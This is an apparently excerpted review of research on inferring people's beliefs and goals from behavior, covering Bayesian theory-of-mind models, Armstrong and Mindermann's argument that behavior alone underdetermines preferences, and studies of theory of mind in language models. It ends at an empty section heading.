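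Their study with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between players. Without help, the players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The physics that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real game.

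When assistance was on, the system used the learned physics to estimate where the player expected each button press to move the craft. It then chose the action that would come closest to producing that movement in the real game. It needed no description of the player's goal at this point.

With assistance, players succeeded significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement rose from 2.75 to 5.25 for "my intended actions were carried out" and from 1.92 to 4.00 for "I landed between the flags". They also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, which helped them keep the craft steady.

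The assistance clearly worked, but its success is weaker evidence that the system had identified the players' beliefs. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed about gravity. Reddy and colleagues note that people who know the real physics might still plan with a simpler version because the full version is too hard to use.

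### Mistakes without a false belief

Someone who locks themselves out of the house usually knows that the door needs a key but didn't think about it on the way out. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that makes mistakes like this. It looks only a limited number of steps ahead, acts on that partial plan, and then plans again. It can also take the wrong action by accident or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as people do when they misspell a word.

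In the first experiment, people watched an agent in a maze and judged which of three gems it wanted. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one sequence, the agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, without the keys it needed to go further. The 18 people in the analysis recognized the red gem as the goal as soon as the door opened, even though the agent could no longer reach it. The standard Boltzmann model instead shifted its estimate toward the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. The model assumes that the agent has worked out the consequences of every move, so it treated opening that door as evidence that the agent did not want the red gem.

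Across 16 such sequences, the full model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.87. In a second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell a word, and the correlation was 0.86. When the agent spelled "paer", people guessed that it wanted "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because "reap" took fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The extra detail did not always help. Simpler models, including the Boltzmann model, did slightly better on accidental steps in the maze. The Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, perhaps because the agent needed only one or two moves to correct them. Random error seems enough to explain a brief slip, but not a long detour or a plan that can't be undone.

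The Python user may also know that there are two environments but have forgotten to switch. A system that attributes every mistake to a false belief would still infer their goal correctly, but it would probably explain environments to them when they only needed a short reminder. People don't always diagnose mistakes well either. Alanqary and colleagues found that participants correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time, even though their judgments of the goal remained accurate.

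### Sentences about beliefs

People usually describe beliefs in sentences, and an assistant has to connect those sentences to what someone does. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, used another maze with gems, doors and keys, but hid the keys in boxes. Only the player knew what was in each box. Observers rated sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1."

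Their system uses a language model to translate each sentence into logic. It also lists the possible combinations of a goal and box contents, and after each move it gives more weight to the combinations in which the move makes sense. The probability of a sentence is the share of the total weight on combinations in which the sentence is true. For example, if the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1, the system gives a low probability to "The player believes that there is a blue key in box 1."

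Each of the study's 100 participants rated half of the 18 scenarios. The system's ratings of the sentences had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs. A version based on the assumption that players move straight toward their goal, with no side trips for keys, got no higher than 0.19. Pure logic with knowledge of what was in the boxes reached only 0.64, partly because its outputs were only true or false, while people's ratings were graded.

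To reach the correlation of 0.92, the system had to depart from ordinary Bayesian reasoning. "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "There is a red key in box 1", so it should start with a higher probability. Participants mostly ignored this difference. The system matched them best when it started every sentence at 50%, so that the rating reflected only the evidence from the player's actions. When it treated all arrangements as equally likely at the start, the correlation was 0.86. If the sentence "the user thinks the package is missing" also started at 50%, it would get about 92% after the request to reinstall, instead of the 98% it gets with the 80% prior.

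More importantly, the players in this experiment always had true beliefs. The observers were unsure what the player believed only because they could not see into the boxes. Ying and colleagues leave false and partial beliefs to future work, so their results don't show how well the method handles sentences about someone who is wrong.

### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

In most of these studies, researchers decided in advance which beliefs and goals were possible. That works for three food trucks but not for everything people might ask of an assistant. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the possibilities instead. The model takes a description of a situation and a question about someone's mental state, picks out the observable facts, and suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as what the person saw or believes.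 It then estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule, such as how likely someone with a certain belief and goal would be to act as the person did. The system drops unlikely hypotheses and calculates the answer from the rest.

AutoToM also chooses which variables to include. It starts with a small model of the latest moment and adds hidden variables, or earlier moments, when the answer is too uncertain. Each candidate model M gets a score

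U = −H − α · |M|

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty, |M| is the number of hidden variables, and α sets the penalty for each extra variable. Earlier methods that combined language models with Bayesian inference used a fixed set of variables for a few kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM was consistently better than existing methods across several theory-of-mind benchmarks, but it did worse than ROTE on the scripted routines that Jha and colleagues used.

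The scoring formula rewards certainty whether or not the answer is right. After one request to reinstall, the goal-only model assigns 70% to a fresh install, while the joint model, which includes the user's belief, assigns 92% to a running program and so scores higher. After two requests, the goal-only model would score higher, because it assigns 99% to the wrong goal, while the joint model assigns about 90% to the right one if the user's belief hasn't changed in between. AutoToM might avoid this problem in practice, since it starts with the latest action and its language model may include beliefs from the start.

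### Costs of modeling beliefs

Inferring beliefs as well as goals takes far more computation than inferring goals alone. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a computer are relevant, it has about a million possible states, and a belief is a probability distribution over all of them. The planner also has to work out what someone would do for each combination of a belief and a goal. According to Baker and colleagues, finding the best plan for someone who can't see everything is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states. Their task with hidden carts had only 24 possible worlds. They suggest that a neural network could learn to make fast approximate inferences, or that a system could alternate between updating beliefs and updating desires instead of considering every pair at once.

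The list of hypotheses is another weak point, since Bayes' rule assigns probability only to the beliefs on it. Some users may ask for a reinstallation because they suspect that the package's files are damaged. Suppose 10% of all users suspect this, which reduces the share who think the package is missing from 80% to 70%, and that they ask for a reinstallation 90% of the time whatever their goal. After the request, the probability that the user suspects damaged files is about 15%. A system without this hypothesis gives it zero probability and may never check the files. Using a language model to suggest hypotheses makes such gaps less likely, but doesn't rule them out.

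The planner can be wrong too. If 30% of the users who know about the environment ask for a reinstallation out of habit, rather than 2%, the probability that this user already knows rises from about 2% to about 10%. The inferred goal barely changes in this case, but in the maze with the locked gems, the wrong planner led to inferring the wrong goal. More data won't necessarily fix this, because a different planner combined with different beliefs and goals can explain the same actions. There are proofs that we can't always tell from behavior alone which explanation is right.

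## Why behavior alone does not reveal what a person believes or wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any pattern of behavior is compatible with any goal. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. Together, the two produce the person's policy π, which lists what the person would do in every situation:

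p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behavior π and has to work out the planner p and the reward R. This has no unique answer, because for any R there is a planner that outputs π regardless of R.

### Three wrong explanations that fit perfectly

Suppose the Python user faces only two situations, each with two options. After the error, the user asks for a reinstallation instead of switching environments. When the program runs, the user keeps working instead of reinstalling anything. The last three columns of this table show the rewards in three of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations.

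| Situation | Option | Chosen? | Perfect optimizer | Perfect anti-optimizer | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error appears | Reinstall | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Error appears | Switch environments | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program runs | Keep working | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Program runs | Reinstall | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect optimizer always picks the option with the highest reward, and the anti-optimizer always picks the one with the lowest. The indifferent agent wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. All three explanations predict every choice correctly.

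These three interpretations of the user have different implications for an assistant. If the user is a perfect optimizer, there is nothing to improve, and the assistant should keep reinstalling. If the user is an anti-optimizer, the assistant should switch environments, which happens to be right, but it should also interrupt the working program to reinstall the package. If the user is indifferent, it doesn't matter what the assistant does.

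Armstrong and Mindermann also draw on an earlier proof that if a system knows nothing about the planner, then whatever the system does, its shortfall under some possible goal is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

These explanations look contrived, and scientists usually reject such explanations in favor of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

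Any planner and reward that explain the behavior are enough to reproduce it, since running the planner on the reward gives the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three explanations in the table adds only a few lines to that description, such as "give 1 to whatever the person does", so all three are close to the minimum length.

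An explanation that gives the user the opposite goal is about as simple as the correct one. It reverses the sign of the reward and adds an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, so it predicts the same behavior. Under this explanation, the user wants the program to fail but consistently chooses actions that help it work.

Armstrong and Mindermann further argue, but don't prove, that the correct explanation is more complex than the ones in the table. Their main reason is that it has to specify how much of each choice was a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The prices alone don't show how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about such judgments, both across and within cultures.

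The proof doesn't rule out the possibility that the shortest description of human behavior refers to people's goals and beliefs. The correct explanation would then be the shortest, and the ones in the table would be slightly longer. Even a slight difference could matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. But nobody has found such a description, so a developer can't rely on it.

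### A walk to a closed shop

False beliefs create the same difficulty. Suppose someone is walking toward a closed shop. They may want groceries and think the shop is open, or they may know it is closed and want exercise. Watching them walk for another ten minutes doesn't help, because both explanations predict that they will keep walking.

It would help to see what the person does after a neighbor tells them the shop is closed. Suppose 5% of people who want groceries would keep going, compared with 90% of those who want exercise. If this person keeps going, the odds shift toward exercise by a factor of 18. Seeing whether they try the door would help too. An observation separates the explanations only if those explanations predict different behavior, and changing what the person knows is often a good way to get such an observation.

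Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help to distinguish these two explanations.

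But these tests also depend on assumptions about the planner. The person who keeps walking may not have believed the neighbor, or may be walking to the shop out of habit. Unless we assume some limit on how people can go wrong, every new observation also has several explanations.

The strength of a desire is just as hard to separate from the strength of a belief. Someone who values groceries at 10 and gives the shop a 10% chance of being open expects as much from the walk as someone who values them at 1 and is certain the shop is open. Wei and colleagues, whose method infers rewards and beliefs together, acknowledge this problem and reduce it by assuming in advance how accurate the person's beliefs about the world are.

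### The argument and some replies

The full argument has five steps:

1. A system can observe only what people do, which includes what they say.
2. What people do depends on what they want, what they believe and how they plan.
3. Different combinations of wants, beliefs and planning would lead to the same actions in every situation.
4. Neither more observations nor a preference for simplicity reliably picks out the right combination.
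5. The system therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observing them.

Observing people in many situations helps if the system already knows how they plan. The shop example shows why, and Skalse and Abate cite research in which combining several environments narrowed the range of possible rewards. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the wrong explanations still fit all of that behavior.

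A better reply is to use tasks with a known goal to learn how the person plans, as Reddy and colleagues did, and then use that knowledge to interpret their behavior in new tasks. This works if the person plans the same way in both. It still requires assumptions, because someone has to decide what the person wanted in the first set of tasks.

Another reply is that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior. An AI system could use similar assumptions, such as that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want.

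Asking the person is often the best solution in practice. "Do you want a fresh copy, or do you just want the program to run?" would probably settle the Python user's goal in seconds. But an answer is also behavior, and the policy in the theorem already includes the person's answer to every question. To learn from the answer, the system has to assume that the user understood the question, knows what they want and is telling the truth. Those assumptions are reasonable for a broken program but less safe for broad questions about values. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of such questions can change people's answers.

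### Learning people's biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two of these replies on twelve simulated people who moved through grid mazes containing rewards and penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve also made random errors.

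A neural network served as the planner. In one version, the researchers gave it the true rewards in 7,000 mazes so that it could learn how the person planned before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. In a second version, they gave it no true rewards but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, assuming that people are close to rational. A third version had neither the true rewards nor this training. For comparison, the researchers tested networks with a built-in assumption of either perfect planning or Boltzmann rationality, which did not adjust to the person.

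To judge the inferred rewards, the researchers worked out the best way to pursue them and measured how much of the maximum true reward this would earn. They also tested how well each version predicted the person's moves after the maze walls changed.

| Method | Reward earned, average of all twelve | Reward earned, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
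| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn from known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Start from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Start with no assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The version with no starting assumption predicted the perfect planner's moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A developer who chose the method that predicted best would have picked the worst one for helping.

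Both ways of learning the planner beat the fixed assumptions on average, which gives the replies some support. But the neural network was an imprecise planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the share of reward earned for a person who planned perfectly rose to 98.1%, but it was only 8.7% when that person also made random errors. The artificial people also had the same bias in every maze, whereas real people may have different biases in different tasks.

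### When the assumptions are wrong

Shah and colleagues also describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work. A system that instead attributes the lateness to a preference for immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

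Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate when data is unlimited. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates none, while Boltzmann rationality tolerates many, as long as the person chooses the best option more often than any other in every situation. The inferred reward then still favors the right course of action. The Python user doesn't meet this condition, because the false belief makes reinstalling the most common request. If the reward also has to rank all the other courses of action correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

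A small error in T, the assumed effects of actions, may lead a system to infer a very different reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate first expected. Suppose the system assumes that an action leads to outcomes A and B equally often. Rewards of 0 for both outcomes then predict the same behavior as 1,000 for A and −1,000 for B, because the average is 0 either way. If A actually happens 51% of the time, the second pair makes the action worth 20 instead of 0. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might prevent some of these errors, but only if the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

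A more accurate model of behavior can also reduce the error in the inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate report it did in the experiments in *Human irrationality*. A known bias can even help reveal what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality*, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, so their behavior doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one they like better.

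### Unlimited data about what people do

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because it removes all limits on data and computation, but he argued that it was still wide open.

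A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate that person. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which parts of the person's behavior are mistakes. More accurate predictions don't identify the mistakes, because the mistakes are part of the behavior the system is predicting. Christiano doubts that a model of human mistakes would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behavior.

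He accepts that simple assumptions work in narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational. He doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company. The Python example is closer to driving, since almost everyone agrees on what a working program is.

### Charity and radical interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson considers the similar problem of understanding a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can't tell what a sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, and can't tell what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentence means. Davidson's solution relies on the principle of charity, by which the interpreter treats speakers as right about the world wherever this is plausible.

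David Lewis (1974), in a paper with the same title, asks a broader question: if we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, how do those facts determine what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean? Lewis proposes several constraints on the answer. The beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. They should also be reasonable for someone with his history and evidence, which allows for understandable mistakes.

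These versions of charity can lead to different interpretations of the Python user. An interpreter that makes as many of the user's beliefs true as possible will conclude that the user knows the package is installed and wants a fresh copy. Standard IRL makes the same mistake. Davidson's principle doesn't require this conclusion, since it allows for errors that have a good explanation. Lewis's version leads more directly to the right answer, because someone who has seen only the error message would reasonably think that the package is missing.

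Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It rules out the anti-optimizer, but it can still be wrong about a particular person, such as a user who knows about the environments and reinstalls out of habit.

An online essay, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, distinguishes two purposes for interpreting people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as a rational agent because this helps us predict it. The essay proposes a "preference stance", in which we try to find out what people want in order to satisfy those wants.

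### What each approach has to assume

This problem doesn't affect a system that only predicts behavior, because the explanations in the first table all lead to the same predictions. A system that helps people has to choose between those explanations, because helping sometimes means doing something other than what the person would have done. Training an assistant to maximize ratings makes this choice implicitly, by assuming that users' ratings perfectly reflect what they want, even if their commands do not.

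Belief modeling requires making the choice from the start. The joint model's 92% probability that the user wanted a running program depended on assumptions about how users with each belief and goal would act. Observing more users could improve those numbers, but only with further assumptions about how people plan or what some of them want. But belief modeling lets developers state these assumptions openly and test some of their consequences, for example by telling users about the second environment and seeing whether they change their request.

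A system's assumptions about how rationally people choose also affect whether it can recognize exploitation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative ads and then conclude from the purchases that people really like the products. That conclusion follows if the system assumes that people always choose rationally, but the same sales figures are also consistent with the ads having led some buyers to act against their own wishes.

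## Whether language models that predict people also model their beliefs

A simple rule, such as "the Python user will install any package the error names," can predict what people do without representing what they believe. But covering many situations this way takes many rules. Suppose there are five ways to come to think a package is missing, such as reading an error message or hearing it from a colleague, and six things a person might do as a result. Linking every cue directly to every action takes 30 rules, while linking the five cues to one internal variable, and that variable to the six actions, takes only 11. Training a network to predict many people in many situations may therefore favor a variable that works like a belief. It is hard to tell from a particular network's predictions whether it has such a variable, and psychologists met the same difficulty decades ago with chimpanzees.

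### Chimpanzees and rules about behavior

In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videos of a person with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. Sarah then chose between photographs and usually picked the one that showed a solution. Premack and Woodruff took this as evidence that she understood what the person wanted.

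Dennett and other philosophers commented that a convincing test of belief modeling would need a false belief. If someone knows where the food is, an observer can predict where they will go from the food's location alone. If the food has moved without their knowledge, the location and the belief lead to different predictions. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into an experiment for children in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place, then sees it moved while the character is away. The child passes if they expect the character to look in the old place.

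Even a model that passes may not be modeling beliefs, because the behavioral rule "people look for things where they left them" also gives the right answer. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised this objection to experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant chimpanzee could not see. The low-ranking animals may have worked out what the dominant one saw, or they may have learned that dominant animals go after food they have been facing. An animal can only work out what another one sees from cues such as where it is facing, so experiments of this type always allow both explanations.

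Povinelli and Vonk favored a test with two visors that look alike except for their color. The chimpanzee tries on each and discovers that it can see through only one. Then it meets people wearing the visors. It has never watched anyone behave in a visor, so it has no learned rule about what wearers do. The philosopher Robert Lurz thinks the chimpanzee could still pass without understanding what the wearer sees, since it may have learned only what a wearer is unable to do. In *Mindreading Animals* (2011), he proposes tests that use illusions, in which the animal knows what an object really is but has to predict what another individual will do based on how the object looks to that individual.

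Language models make the problem worse in one respect, because their training text contains many rules about behavior and often includes the tests themselves. But researchers can change something inside a model and see whether its predictions change.

### A network trained only on behavior

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behavior of simulated agents in a grid world. Each agent preferred one of four colored objects but had to reach a star first, and in the main experiment it could see only a five-by-five area around itself. When it stepped on the star, the objects had a 10% chance of swapping places. ToMnet saw the whole grid, including swaps the agent missed.

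One part of ToMnet summarizes how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, and another summarizes the current episode so far. A third part uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. The training data contained no information about beliefs. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 new ones.

For the false-belief test, the researchers led agents past the preferred object to the star and then swapped the objects. Agents that could see the swap became much less likely to turn back toward the old location. Agents too far away to see it turned back as if the objects had not been swapped. ToMnet predicted both patterns, although it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. When the agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet inferred each agent's range from its past behavior. The results were much the same when the training data contained no swaps.

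That last result is the closest one here to the visor test, because ToMnet could not have copied how agents behave after a swap they missed. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a theory of mind can arise just from observing competent agents. But Povinelli and Vonk could reply that ToMnet had learned a good rule: agents respond to what has been within a certain distance of them. ToMnet also could not report an agent's beliefs until the researchers trained it on beliefs that the simulated agents reported, and real people do not supply such a record.

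*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the separation into the network. The simulated pedestrians have preferences among 24 places and beliefs about which are open. The network estimates both and predicts the destination from those estimates and the current route, so a researcher can change the estimated beliefs and leave the rest alone. Marking a place as closed in the estimated beliefs lowered the predicted probability that the pedestrian would go there, though not in a simple way.

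This method requires data on actual beliefs during training. Doering and colleagues point out that without such data, nobody can distinguish a model that infers beliefs from one that has learned something that only correlates with them in behavior.

### Familiar stories with small changes

Language models have already passed the standard false-belief test. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, both the models and the human participants made almost no errors on it, even with newly written stories. But the paper cautions that the models might have succeeded by some simpler means than tracking beliefs, since small changes to the stories can cause models to fail.

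*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the best-known examples, which come from the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In the original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed the bag held chocolate, as though it had learned that stories with misleading labels end in mistakes.

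However, Keller and Eisenmann also report a reply by Pi and colleagues (2025), who traced many of these errors to poor knowledge of the physical world. The models had failed to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag, and stating this in the story fixed many of the errors. Neither passing nor failing a false-belief test therefore establishes whether a model represents beliefs.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do better on altered stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found only two alterations that they got completely wrong. In one, a model wrote that the story was a classic false-belief task, although the change had made it something else. The paper argues that noticing the change required picturing the scene. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models, points out that researchers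 still disagree about whether these tests measure the same thing in models as in people.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) examined the internal activity of two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeek. In one of the paper's stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

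They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from this activity. Many of Mistral's heads indicated whether the statement was true. Probes for whether Noor believed it did no better than chance on most heads, but were more than 80% accurate on a small group in the middle layers.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the models used it, the researchers pushed the activity of the most informative heads in the direction the probes associated with "Noor believes this, but it is false". They then asked the models questions about what the characters believed.

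| Model | Correct when the belief is false | Correct when the belief is true | Correct in both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral, after the push | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, after the push | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Pushing in random directions had little effect, so the direction matters. The push made Mistral much better at telling the two versions of a story apart, but in DeepSeek it mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The share of stories that DeepSeek got right in both versions hardly changed, as we would expect if the push had simply made it more likely to answer that the character is mistaken.

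The directions found with belief questions also had some effect on predictions of what characters would do, raising Mistral's accuracy in false-belief stories from 30% to 40%. This suggests that the two tasks share some of the same internal information, although Mistral was still wrong more often than not. Bortoletto and colleagues later found in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* that probes for beliefs work better on larger models and on models with further training, but that the representations are sensitive to changes in prompt wording.

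*Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads", attention heads that help keep a fact separate from what someone believes about it, in two small Pythia models and a model from another family, OLMo. A model that confuses the two may correctly name New Jersey as the host of the 2026 World Cup final, but answer wrongly once the text mentions a person who believes otherwise. The heads in the smaller Pythia model formed during its initial training, when its only task was to predict text. This is fairly direct evidence that learning to predict what people write can produce parts that deal with beliefs.

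### Naming a belief and using it

A model may be able to state what someone believes (explicit theory of mind) and still not use that belief to predict what the person will do (applied theory of mind). Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions, each with two options:

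- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold?
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to work out for itself that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators judged valid in every respect. These are the scores of some of the 21 models, where guessing would give 50%:

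| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored below chance on judgment, so they were not just guessing. In about 85% of the stories, GPT-4o made mistakes like calling Mary's purchase unreasonable. It judged people as if they knew everything the model had read. Standard IRL makes the same assumption. Some of these errors may come from the question's wording, since a model could read "reasonable" as asking whether buying moldy chips is a good idea. But the behavior question doesn't have this ambiguity, and most models did poorly on it too.

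Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its behavior score only to 62.8%. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbor sees her with it. With this prompt, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbor would keep a safe distance because of the snake, without considering whether the neighbor knew the snake was there.

Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness worked much better. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behavior score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgment score from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behavior but only 42.2% on judgment. So the models could often use the belief when reminded of it, but they did not reliably apply it without a reminder.

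Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found an even wider gap in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behavior questions. A reminder raised the behavior score to 63.2%, and combining the reminder with brief extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model a solved example instead raised its behavior score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so it had not simply learned to take beliefs into account.

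These models are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the most capable models. The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. In Gu and colleagues' version, the same Llama model scored 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behavior. GPT-5, the newest model in their comparison, came out in 2025, and several generations of stronger models have followed.

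Language models can answer incorrectly even when they are given the relevant beliefs. Saxena and colleagues tested three models on DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over time, and gave them a table of each character's correct mental states. Llama still answered only 22.0% of the questions correctly, and the best model answered 42.2%. These scores are above chance, since the questions had seven or eight options, but the models clearly had trouble with more than identifying what the characters believed.

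### Acting on what others believe

*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer et al., 2025) draws a related distinction between literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's actions to them. A model might correctly predict that its opponent will play rock again and still fail to play paper. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that language models in that study did much worse when they had to apply theory of mind in a repeated game.

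Ackerman also tested 28 models released since May 2024 in a game where the right move depends on what a teammate believes. Characters enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. The teammate then has to name what is in one of the containers, and a correct answer earns the team a point. Before the teammate answers, the model can either tell the teammate what is there, for a half-point penalty, or pass. It should tell the teammate only if the teammate has a false belief about what is there.

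A simple rule such as "tell anyone who was out of the room" isn't enough. In some rounds nothing changes while the teammate is away, and in others someone moves the object and then puts it back. The teammate's belief is true in both cases, so the model should save the half point. To do this, it has to compare what the teammate last saw with what is in the container now.

Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, while newer models did about as well as ten human players under the same condition. With reasoning, the best models were almost perfect. This is the strongest evidence in this section that current models can use beliefs, not only name them.

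Ackerman also made the rounds longer. Adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect on models that answered without written reasoning, but adding more changes in what the characters knew or believed made them less accurate. We would expect this from a model that tracks beliefs, although a model that tracks who saw each move could show the same pattern. Without written reasoning, even the most capable models could not detect when they themselves had missed something and needed to ask.

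Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, asked whether players' choices look more like learning from rewards or reasoning about an opponent. In one game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The researchers fitted several accounts to the employee's choices over 150 rounds. In one, the employee learns only which choices have been rewarded. In another, the employee predicts what the employer will do from past choices, and in a third, the employee also considers how their own choices influence the employer. The third account fitted human players best.

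GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while most of the other models earned less. The other models did better when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice first. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, and its predictions were better than chance. But DeepSeek's payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance, and Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4 with predictions worse than chance. These two can't have improved by understanding the employer correctly. They may have improved by changing their choices more often, which was associated with higher payoffs across the groups.

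In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent and outperformed the human players. Sohail and colleagues see signs that language models reason about others' minds, though the models differ widely. This evidence comes from behavior, so the objection to the chimpanzee experiments applies here too. But the evidence does make the simplest alternative, learning only from rewards, less plausible for a model that adapts this well.

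### When the mistaken person is the user

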